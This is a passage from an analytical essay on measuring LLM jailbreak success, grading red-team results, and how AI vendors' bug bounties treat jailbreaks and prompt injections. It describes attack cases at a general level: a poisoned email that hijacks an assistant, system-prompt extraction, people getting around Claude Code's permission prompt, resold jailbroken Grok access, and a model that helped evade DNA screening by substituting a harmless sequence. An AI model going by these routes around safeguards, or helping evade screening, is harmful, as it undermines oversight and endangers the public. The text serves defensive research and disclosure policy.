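Most published results give the share of attempts that succeed, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, provides recent figures. In November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would grow like this:

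| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 16% | 51% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |
| 100 | 76% | 99.7% |

An attacker would have an even chance of succeeding after about 50 attempts against Astra and about 12 against Neon. A person could make either number of attempts in an afternoon, and an automated script could make them much faster. The extra 38 or so attempts needed against Astra help the defender mainly if someone is monitoring the account and notices the failures.

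Real attempts are not independent, however. An average success rate of 1.4% could mean that every attack has a small chance of working, or that 1.4% of attacks work nearly every time and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a bad attack 50 times achieves nothing. Attackers also differ in skill. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models in its public Arena, and that 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. If attempts were independent and succeeded at that rate, 94% of people who sent 100 messages would succeed at least once. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever did, although the average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, but the successes were clearly concentrated among certain people.

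The success rate also depends on the choice of attacks, so a percentage from one set of attacks can't be compared with a percentage from another. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safety training but no classifiers. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time on a sample of prompts from the bounty's participants, and 86% of the time on a set of machine-written prompts. The two tests used different versions of the model and different questions, but much of the gap probably arose because the researchers had removed from the machine-written set any prompt that failed even on a model with no safeguards.

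If no attempt succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true success rate. When n independent attempts all fail, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This limit is the highest success rate p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p of roughly 3/n when p is small. After 300 failed attempts, the rate is probably below 1%.

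The rule of three assumes that the next attempt will be like the earlier ones, but attackers learn and change their methods. In the bounty for the intermediate version of the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested, 569,000 attempts produced no jailbreak that answered every question as fully as an unprotected model. By the rule, the success rate should have been below about one in 190,000, yet experts outside the bounty still broke the system. The bound held for the bounty's participants but did not cover people with better tools and more persistence. Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, their success rate rises from almost zero to almost one.

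FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, but it calls that result "not a certificate of safety" because it covers only the attacks that FAR.AI ran.

### Grading the answers

A grader has to decide whether each answer would really help an attacker. Anthropic used a model for this because no team of experts could read all 300,000 chats. Graders usually work from a rubric. Suppose the supermarket wants to know whether a customer has extracted its lemon tart recipe. The grader first gets the recipe from an assistant with no rules and lists its important points, such as the oven temperature, the ratio of eggs to lemon and how long to chill the pastry. An answer then scores a point for each item it includes.

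A useless answer can score well on a rubric like this. Three thousand words about citrus desserts might mention most of the items without explaining how to make a tart. In the private bounty, many of the highest-scoring reports relied on very long answers, or on questions reworded so blandly that they no longer asked the model for anything harmful. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attackers had targeted the weakest part of the system, the grading, rather than the classifiers. They think many answers that passed were much less useful than their scores indicated.

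Jailbreaks can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 very hard multiple-choice science questions. It got 74.2% right normally, 49% with one type of jailbreak and 32.3% with another. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. A novice who relied on the second jailbreak would get confident, detailed and mostly wrong instructions. But Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find new jailbreaks that do less damage than either.

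Graders also make the opposite mistake. In the public challenge, the grading model sometimes refused to read an answer because it looked dangerous. This happened with about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that regrading would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions, so the effect was small, and most participants ran the grader again. The grader gave attackers another advantage by showing them immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a real weapon would have to try the instructions to find out.

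Experts are better at judging whether an answer would work, so SecureBio had its virologists question GPT-6.2 Astra by hand as well as running automated tests. When asked to help a dangerous DNA sequence evade screening, for example, the model sometimes substituted a harmless sequence and then helped with that. A grader looking for dangerous sequences might pass this as safe, but SecureBio did not, because the same help could work on a dangerous sequence. However, experts are expensive and may disagree, as reviewers did in Anthropic's 2022 exercise. It is sensible to have a model grade every answer and experts check a sample, especially answers close to the threshold.

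Whoever grades the answers should use the same standard throughout. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a benchmark in which one automated grader scores a model's answers to ordinary harmful requests and then its answers under attack. The difference between the two scores is the "Resilience Gap". Across 39 text models, the average safety score fell by about 20 percentage points under attack. The gap has to be read alongside the score before the attack, because a model that already answers every harmful request has no gap.

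### Reporting, fixing and retesting

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how quickly a problem can be reported, fixed and retested. SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026 and told OpenAI four days later that the model, without its classifiers, had almost stopped refusing requests to evade DNA screening. On November 6 OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused all of these requests with the classifiers still off. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and the public release followed on November 17. The retest used the same task as the original test, so it shows that OpenAI fixed this behaviour but is weaker evidence about similar requests outside that task.

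By May 2025, Anthropic had put real-time classifiers into its products, along with more powerful ones that checked conversations afterwards for signs of a jailbreak. Further testing led to a design that reads the request and answer together. Anthropic says this version adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the original, and refuses 87% fewer harmless requests.

The cost saving is large, but the other gains are less certain. The 87% reduction in refusals compares a rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the old system with updated settings and measured its refusal rate at 0.073%, and against that figure the improvement is about a third. On robustness, they counted serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained answers to more than five of eight questions. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old system and one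 in 198,000 on the new. The new rate is lower, but if the new system were no better than the old, testers would average between three and four vulnerabilities in that many attempts and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The count alone therefore doesn't prove that the new system is harder to break, though it probably is, since its design closed known holes.

Since June 2026, Claude has also assessed its own conversations. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking the model whether the conversation was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Comparing the method with another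 classifier cannot reveal misuse that both miss. Because most conversations are harmless, a 1% error rate also produces many false alarms. The method helps decide which conversations to review, but only after the user has the answer, so it would have made no difference to a contest in which nobody's account was at risk.

FAR.AI's talk *State of Jailbreaks* attributes models' improved resistance to jailbreaks to effort and investment by developers. It reports no evidence yet that the main cause is models getting smarter, which some people had hoped would be enough by itself. Anthropic's record fits the talk's explanation, since most of its progress came from adding and rebuilding classifiers.

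### The charge of security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises to support their charge of "security theater", a show that reassures people without making them much safer. The exercises included the tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, as well as the 2023 DEF CON event. The organisers did not agree on what red teaming was, and many set vague goals, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Volunteers and crowdworkers with little time kept returning to behaviour that was easy to provoke, so harder and possibly more serious attacks might go untested. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the failures found. Feffer and colleagues did not think red teaming was useless, and allowed that companies might do it well in private.

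They proposed a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Organisers have since answered many of them in practice. Anthropic's 2025 challenge had a defined target and harm and a written standard for success, and the company published the outcome when participants succeeded. MLCommons keeps the data, settings and logs from each test so that others can audit it. SecureBio describes what it found and what OpenAI changed, and reviews its own work against AEF-1, a published standard for independent assessments. FAR.AI and Gray Swan run the same tests on competing companies' models, which no developer can do in its own exercise.

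Tests have become more precise but narrower in scope. The best-measured harms are weapons and cyberattacks, where almost everyone agrees that the model should refuse. Artificial Analysis leaves out bias, manipulation and political preference because the right answer is a matter of judgement. There is some danger that professionals will now test what is easy to grade, much as the crowds in 2023 attacked what was easy to provoke. Outsiders also still can't check the work in full because, for good reasons, Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, and FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks.

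Feffer and colleagues also wanted organisers to say in advance how much risk they would accept. In its account of the challenge, Anthropic names no result that would have kept the classifiers out of its products. It had warned at the start that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak. Somebody found one, and Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind three months later. That was probably the right decision, given that safety training alone had stopped only 14% of the machine-written attacks. But without a threshold set beforehand, outsiders cannot tell whether any result would have changed the decision.

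## Why most vendors exclude jailbreaks from bug bounties

People keep finding jailbreaks after red teaming ends, for as long as a model is in use, but most vendors do not pay for reports of them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 companies that sell AI products handle reports of flaws. Only 11 companies' policies mentioned jailbreaks, and eight of those companies, including some of the largest developers, excluded them. But every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Most of the companies that did not mention jailbreaks either had written nothing about AI flaws or had no public way to report any flaw.

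### Policy violations and security vulnerabilities

A policy violation is output that breaks the developer's rules on content or use. Most policy violations only give the user an answer that the vendor would refuse to give, whereas a security vulnerability like the one in the online shop lets someone cross a boundary protecting the data, account or system of another party, which can be the vendor itself.

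The supermarket's lemon tart jailbreak is a policy violation, while the hidden text that put chutney in a customer's basket exploited a security vulnerability.

This test depends on the result of an attack, not the method. Piao and colleagues describe a similar view, in which a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether the attacker exploited a database or a language model. Red Hat, a business software company, likewise does not class harmful output as a security vulnerability if it leaves the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems intact. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's red team also separates security impacts, such as stolen data, from safety impacts, such as hate speech.

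The table applies the test to six cases.

| Case | Does it cross a boundary? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A user provokes the model into a rude answer | No | Policy violation |
| A user gets instructions for a weapon | No | Policy violation |
| A poisoned email makes an assistant send its user's files to a stranger | Yes, around the user's data | Security vulnerability |
| A user gets the model to reveal its system prompt | Only if the prompt contains something secret | Depends on the contents |
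| A user gets the model to reveal reasoning that the vendor hides | Yes, around the vendor's data | Security vulnerability |
| A banned user gets back into the service | Yes, around the vendor's accounts | Security vulnerability |

The main limit of the test is that it identifies the kind of flaw but does not measure the harm, so the rude answer and the weapons instructions get the same result. Some vendors assess harm separately. Microsoft's current classification of AI flaws has one category for CBRN content that reveals information "not readily available publicly" and another for bad language. OpenAI and Anthropic also run private bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons.

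Most vendors treat the poisoned email as a security vulnerability. Microsoft rates such an attack "critical" if it can steal another user's data without the victim clicking on anything, and "important", one level lower, if the victim has to click. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is an exception. When it was called xAI, it told researchers to send prompt injections to the same safety address as jailbreaks instead of its paid programme. Earlier, in December 2024, Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* quoted a researcher who had reported prompt injections that could leak users' information. xAI had dismissed all of those reports, closing them as "Informational".

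Companies agree less about the system prompt, the standing instructions a vendor gives a model before the user's first message. Microsoft does not consider extracting it a vulnerability. Google decided in 2023 to accept such reports only when the prompt contained sensitive information. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies that run these programmes, lists leaked system prompts among security vulnerabilities. Google's approach fits the test best, because extracting a prompt that the vendor expects people to read does no harm, while extracting one that contains a password does. Even then, the best fix is to remove the password from the prompt.

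Vendors seem more willing to pay for reports of unwanted answers when those answers harm the vendor itself. For example, many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and developers may keep some of that text private. As with a jailbreak, someone can extract it just by typing, without harming any other user, yet OpenAI pays for reports of models revealing proprietary information about their reasoning. Piao and colleagues found a similar pattern with model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers. Nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction accepted reports of it, probably because the vendor's intellectual property was at stake.

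### What the programmes cover and pay

OpenAI opened its first public bug bounty on April 11, 2023, offering from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for exceptional ones. TechTarget reported that the rules excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they had an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on an OpenAI service. A July 2024 version of the rules listed examples that would earn nothing, including getting the model to explain "how to do bad things" or to write malicious code. Above the list, in capital letters, OpenAI told readers to stop, read it and not skim, which suggests that people had been submitting jailbreaks anyway. The company did promise safe harbour for research on these issues.

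Google excluded jailbreaks when it extended its bug bounty to generative AI in October 2023, and again when it launched a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the highest standard reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as the Gemini app. A leak of sensitive data can earn up to $15,000. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives $30,000 as the maximum for outstanding reports.

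Google's announcement also excluded prompt injections, even though Google rewards reports of attacks that leak data or alter accounts, and a prompt injection can do both. This is probably because Google pays for what an attack does to a victim, not for manipulating the model. Its 2023 rules made this explicit by accepting prompt injections that changed a victim's account without the victim noticing.

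Microsoft bases its payments on a flaw's severity. It published a severity classification for AI flaws in August 2023, in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, and launched a bounty for its AI assistant that October. The *Copilot Bounty Program* now pays between $250 and $30,000, with up to $8,000 for manipulating the model's responses and $30,000 for injecting code into the service. It excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker, as well as harmful content, which Microsoft may investigate but does not rate for severity. Since an award requires a severity rating of at least "moderate", a jailbreak that produced weapons instructions would not qualify even without the explicit exclusion.

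The other large vendors have similar rules. Anthropic's May 2026 policy limited its general bounty to its infrastructure and code. Meta accepts reports of privacy and security flaws in its language models, such as ways to extract training data, and its minimum reward is $500. The rules SpaceXAI published as xAI set security rewards of $250 to $20,000 and excluded "self-exploitation", meaning flaws that do not affect other users or employees. Most jailbreaks would fit that description.

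OpenAI broadened its bounties on March 25, 2026, by launching a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm but aren't security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. It covers hijacked agents, revealed reasoning and ways to evade an account ban. Flaws that let users reach data or features beyond their permissions still go to the security programme. Ban evasion is a security vulnerability under the test, so the division between OpenAI's two programmes doesn't quite match it.

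The new programme still excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so a jailbreak with an obvious fix might conceivably qualify.

For prompt injections that hijack an agent, OpenAI requires the attack to work at least 50% of the time. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) describes a problem at Google that this rule avoids. When staff fail to reproduce an attack, they cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the reporter did, or the attack works only once in a hundred tries. At a 1% success rate, staff would need 69 attempts for an even chance of seeing the attack work. At 50%, five attempts give them a 97% chance.

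OpenAI's threshold makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. If an attacker sent an email containing malicious instructions to 10,000 people whose assistants read their mail, and the attack worked 5% of the time, the attacker would take over about 500 assistants despite falling far below the threshold.

OpenAI's security programme also pays far more than its safety programme. The safety programme launched with a maximum of $7,500, according to Quinn, and a jailbreak submitted outside a private campaign earns nothing. OpenAI had already raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported. It increased most of its security rewards again in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, writes that the midpoints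 of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses, which is about 23 times the safety programme's maximum at launch.

### The arguments for exclusion

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws of any kind, including jailbreaks. Eight vendors said the flaw had no clear security impact, which was the most common reason. Seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five said it could not be reproduced reliably, and four considered the risk low. Only two said they could not patch the flaw.

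**A jailbreak affects only the user's own session.** Brown and Jaycox give this as a reason why Google finds it hard to assess what harm a jailbreak does to users. It is a fair reason for a security team to ignore most jailbreaks, because no customer has lost anything. But a jailbreak may endanger people who have never used the product. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, November 2026) describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. If someone carried out such a plan, a measure of harm to the platform's users would not include the victims.

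*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. Both want vendors to accept more jailbreak reports.

**The information a jailbreak produces is often available from a search engine.** OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes, for example, jailbreaks that return easily searchable information, and Google's 2023 rules excluded harmful answers already available online. A company has little reason to pay for such a jailbreak, since blocking it would not keep the information from anyone.

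However, this argument supports setting a minimum level of harm, not excluding every jailbreak. Microsoft's classification offers a possible minimum. Its category for malicious uses covers content that greatly reduces the effort or expertise needed to do harm, especially when the model reveals or combines information that is not widely available. For example, a model may combine information from 20 scattered web pages into one working plan. Applying this standard requires knowledge of the subject, which makes jailbreaks more expensive to assess. A web security engineer probably can't judge whether a chemistry answer goes beyond the textbooks.

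**There may be no end to jailbreaks.** Brown and Jaycox write that any given model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, and that stopping them all may be "completely infeasible". If so, buying them one at a time might achieve very little. Suppose the supermarket's recipe assistant has 1,000 jailbreaks, all equally easy to find. If the supermarket buys 50 for $500 each and blocks them, it has spent $25,000, and the next jailbreak an attacker finds still has a 95% chance of working.

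The result is better if many jailbreaks share a weakness. If ten of the 50 use the same disguise, studying them might let the supermarket block all 400 jailbreaks that use it. With the other 40 it bought, it would then have blocked 440, and the attacker's chance would fall to 56%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the value of a report depends on how many other jailbreaks it helps to stop. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, a large or even infinite supply is not a good enough reason to refuse reports. Vendors already pay for reports of flaws in their ordinary software without knowing how many remain.

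**Jailbreaks are not discrete bugs.** OpenAI's 2024 rules describe model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is a problem for bounties, which usually pay only the first person to report each bug. In the online shop, two customers might report the same missing check on order numbers in different words, but a programmer could trace both reports to the same lines of code. If two people get the recipe assistant to explain lemon tart with differently worded stories, no line of code shows whether they found one flaw or two. Brown and Jaycox say that Google found it hard to write fair rules for such duplicates.

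This is probably the strongest practical argument against paying for jailbreaks. Vendors make similar judgements about ordinary flaws. Anthropic's general bounty pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, and Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* let a panel treat closely related reports as one. To check whether two jailbreaks share a cause, a vendor could block one and see whether the other still works. But this would be slow, and the answer might depend on how broadly the vendor chose to fix the first. Someone denied payment on that basis would have good reason to complain.

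At least one bounty, Mozilla's 0DIN, accepts jailbreaks despite this difficulty. It takes reports about other companies' models, and its *Program Scope* lists rewards across its categories from $500 up to $15,000 for severe flaws. Google said in December 2024 that it planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to work out how to rate their impact and identify duplicates. Ten months later, it still excluded jailbreaks from its new programme.

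**Reports would overwhelm the staff who check them.** Security teams already spend much of their triage time on reports that lead nowhere. Meta received nearly 10,000 reports in 2024 and paid for nearly 600, or about one in 17 (*Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024*, 2025). Finding a security flaw usually takes some technical knowledge, but anyone who can type can try to jailbreak a chatbot, so payments for jailbreaks could attract far more reports. Google's AI programme, which excluded jailbreaks, received just over 140 reports in its first year.

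A vendor can reduce the load by narrowing what it accepts. 0DIN, for example, refuses jailbreaks about illegal drugs for some models. A vendor could also require reporters to show that a technique works on several kinds of request before staff review the report. Staff would still have to reject reports that ignored the rules, as they do now. The risk of too many reports is a better argument against paying for jailbreaks than against accepting them, since people have less reason to send weak reports to an unpaid channel.

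**Fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across teams.** Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google as saying that these problems require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". In an ordinary bounty, a report can go straight to the engineers responsible for the faulty code. A jailbreak may require changes to the model's safety training and its classifiers, and advice from someone who understands the dangerous subject. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that every fix takes so long.

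A vendor can keep accepting reports of a flaw even when the fix is slow. People kept finding ways around the prompt that asks for permission before Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs a command. Anthropic decided that it needed a broader fix. While working on one, it continued to welcome reports through its general bounty, but warned that it would probably close many as duplicates. Microsoft's Copilot bounty likewise does not usually pay for types of flaw for which the company is already working on a broad solution. Both rules withhold some payments while the work continues, but neither permanently excludes a type of flaw.

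### Where vendors send jailbreak reports instead

Most of these vendors still say they want to know about jailbreaks. OpenAI has offered a web form, and Google uses feedback buttons inside its products. Microsoft has an "AI derived harm" category on its security reporting portal, and Anthropic and SpaceXAI provide email addresses. Excluding jailbreaks from a bounty is much easier to defend if these channels work.

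Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback forms and found them unsuitable for reporting a serious jailbreak. On the first form, a user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it offensive or unsafe, or say that the model took a harmful action. Google does not acknowledge the report, and the user cannot find out what happened to it. The second form, for reporting illegal content, asks why the response was unlawful in the user's country and carries a warning that Google may take no action. Both forms cover a single response and provide no way to describe the jailbreak that produced it, so someone with a universal jailbreak could report one bad answer but not the technique that would produce hundreds more.

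In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. The email included screenshots of harmful responses, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply, although xAI promises in *Trust & Safety* to "take every report seriously".

This evidence is limited to one look at Google's forms and one email to xAI, from two people who are campaigning for better channels. Someone at xAI may have read the email or fixed the problem without replying, but a reporter who hears nothing doesn't know whether the jailbreak still works or would be safe to publish.

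Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also discourages vendors from answering, because a record of known risks could later help someone prove negligence. They cite a warning from legal scholars and OpenAI's former support for a bill limiting developers' liability. Neither shows why xAI did not reply, and having too many messages to answer would explain it just as well.

### Jailbreaks that unlock hacking

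The distinction between policy violations and security vulnerabilities is hardest to apply when a jailbreak gives the user hacking skills. Suppose someone jailbreaks a model into finding a flaw in a hospital's booking system and writing a program that exploits it. The jailbreak gives the user only an answer that the model was meant to refuse, so by the test it is a policy violation. If the user then runs the program and steals patients' records, that crosses a boundary, but the security vulnerability is in the hospital's software. The vendor's systems worked as designed, except for the failed refusal.

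Under its early bounty rules, OpenAI did not pay for malicious code. Google's early rules excluded harmful uses of AI that were "already possible with other tools", such as finding a vulnerability in open-source software, which people could already do with free analysis programs. The reason for Google's exclusion gets weaker as models improve. For example, a jailbreak that removed Fable 5's restrictions on finding software flaws would give attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere.

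Criminals already pay for jailbroken models. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals with the promise that it will answer anything. Researchers at ThreatDown found that the service was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. Three months later, *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) reported a flaw in Grok Build, a programming agent from the same company, which has changed its name again. The flaw exposed sensitive data from thousands of users, including the company itself.

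The Grok Build leak is plainly a security vulnerability, the kind that bounties exist to find. A report of the jailbreak behind Kriminal.ai, however, would have gone to the unpaid safety address under the rules the company published as xAI. Yet a service that sells hacking help to any subscriber could also harm thousands of people, though they would be other companies' customers rather than the company's own.

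Vendors have good reasons not to treat a hacking jailbreak as an ordinary vulnerability. If a jailbroken model explains how to exploit a flaw in a hospital's software, the model's vendor cannot repair that software, and the hospital's own security staff might need the same answer to fix the flaw. Piao and colleagues compare AI companies with the makers of spell-checkers, whom nobody expects to stop their software from correcting the spelling in abusive messages.

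But the vendor is better placed than the victims to act. A hospital that is attacked never sees the conversation and so cannot report the jailbreak, whereas the vendor may be able to block the technique before anyone uses it against other targets. A capable model can also supply most of the skill needed for an attack, far more than a spell-checker adds to an abusive message.

Google has paid for reports of some misuse that harms other people without breaching a system. Its abuse programme, which covered AI products until October 2025, offered $100 to $13,337 for ways to use a normal feature to cause harm. One example was a technique for posting large numbers of fake reviews on Google Maps without detection. Anyone may post a review, so the attacker crosses no access boundary, but honest businesses lose customers. Google wanted the technique and would not pay someone merely for pointing out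 a business with fake reviews. A bounty for jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking could likewise pay for a reusable technique but not for a single piece of malicious code.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty comes close to covering these cases. It accepts reports of an agent carrying out forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's own website, and of other potentially harmful actions if the reporter can show "plausible and material harm". An agent that broke into a hospital's computers would seem to qualify. But if the user had jailbroken the agent first, the programme's exclusion of jailbreaks might apply, and it is unclear from the published rules which provision takes precedence.

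After the US government intervened over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a separate channel for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak that unlocks Fable 5's hacking abilities, and that submitters do not have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

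## The case for paying only for universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous domains

Anthropic and OpenAI exclude jailbreaks from their general bounties, but each also runs a private bounty for universal jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons. Applicants are vetted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company pays them if they get the model to answer a fixed set of forbidden questions. This is a middle position between paying for no jailbreaks and accepting reports from anyone who finds one.

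In August 2024, Anthropic announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard it had not yet released. It had already been paying an invited group for safety problems in its released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore slightly overstates how new the idea was when it says that no technology company at the time had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

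### Why only universal jailbreaks

Paying only for universal jailbreaks avoids several of the problems that lead other vendors to pay for none, including the large number of reports. In a later round, Cunningham and colleagues counted 695,000 attempts against an older version of Anthropic's classifiers. Only four jailbreaks got the model to answer every question in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Staff can study four jailbreaks by hand and probably tell whether any two are the same.

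However, universal jailbreaks are rare only when the safeguards are good. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them tested four leading models and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two, using combinations of simple, public techniques. A vendor in that position would do better to block those techniques first, because a bounty would mostly pay people for repeating them.

The companies also consider universal jailbreaks the most dangerous kind. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's stricter protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make CBRN weapons. Anthropic expects such a person to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which a narrow jailbreak could not provide. It says it is unsure how many attackers would need less help.

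Because the work takes so long, it matters how soon the vendor hears about a jailbreak. Suppose an attacker needs 60 days of help and finds a universal jailbreak on the first day. If a bounty hunter reports the same jailbreak on day 10 and the vendor blocks it, the attacker loses that help with most of the work still to do. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than one day in five to ten.

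A fixed set of questions makes reports comparable. Participants may use entirely different methods, but they face the same questions, and the grader already knows what a useful answer to each one contains. A narrow jailbreak could be about any subject, so each report might need a different expert to grade it.

The case for keeping all this private is that publication can spread information hazards, meaning true information that helps people do harm. Publishing a biological jailbreak can spread both the method and the answers it produced. The vendor can try to block the method, but nobody can take back the answers. The details of an ordinary software flaw, by contrast, lose most of their value to attackers once customers have installed the patch. The fairly safe questions in Anthropic's first round did not remove the danger, because a method that worked on them might also have worked on more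 dangerous ones.

### What the companies offer

| Programme | Entry | Test | Top reward | Partial awards | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | By invitation, after an application | Ten CBRN questions, unreleased classifiers | $15,000 | Yes, rising with the number of questions answered | Not stated in the announcement |
| Anthropic, spring 2025 | Earlier participants and new applicants, by invitation | CBRN questions, unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 | Yes, from $1,500 | Not stated in the announcement |
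| Anthropic, continuing | Rolling applications | Biological questions, newest model | $35,000 | Sliding scale for detail and accuracy | NDA |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Vetted invitees and applicants | One prompt, ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 | $10,000 for the first team to use several prompts, smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | NDA |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | Vetted invitees and applicants | As above, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | As above | NDA |
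| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Vetted invitees and applicants | One prompt, five biological questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion | NDA |
| OpenAI, continuing since July 2026 | Rolling applications | Universal jailbreak of a set biological challenge, GPT-5.6 onwards | $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion | NDA |

Anthropic has narrowed the scope of its bug bounty while raising the rewards. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited universal jailbreaks in high-risk domains including CBRN weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic (2025) limited the next round to CBRN weapons, and the continuing programme covers only biological threats. Participants get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its current classifiers, which also lets Anthropic check whether its monitoring detects people it knows are attacking the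 model.

OpenAI moved in a similar direction. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) gave applicants twelve days to send their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same rewards and added the condition about moderation. The 2026 round dropped the chemistry questions and the $10,000 prize for using several prompts. OpenAI (2026) then made the bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000, which is still less than a third of the maximum that Pogorelec reports for a security flaw.

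It is hard to tell whether these sums are large enough. Anthropic calculated in 2025 that a skilled tester who found a good universal jailbreak in 50 hours would earn $520 an hour from its top reward, which it gave as $26,000. But a tester who fails may get little or nothing. If one 50-hour search in ten succeeds and the rest pay nothing, the average falls to $52 an hour, or $100 an hour with OpenAI's $50,000 reward. In Anthropic's first round, where most of the money went to partial successes, participants earned an average of about $20 per hour worked.

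Anthropic checks whether its rewards are high enough by hiring firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks. It has said that it may raise the rewards if universal jailbreaks turn out to be worth more than it pays.

### What the bounties have found

For Anthropic's 2024 round, Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications, invited 405 people and estimated that 183 took an active part. Anthropic paid $95,000 even though nobody answered all ten questions. Almost $3,000 was for filling in surveys about hours worked, and the rest rewarded partial answers.

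In later rounds, testers did find the universal jailbreaks that the bounty pays for, at least if a jailbreak counts once it draws out half the detail an unprotected model would give. The four that broke the older classifiers took an average of 27 hours to find. When Anthropic tested the design that reads the request and answer together, one person broke it after 100 hours. Testers found five serious but incomplete jailbreaks in a version of that design that needed less computation, after 33 hours on average, and one in the final version, after 30 hours. The hours for the first two systems are the testers' own estimates.

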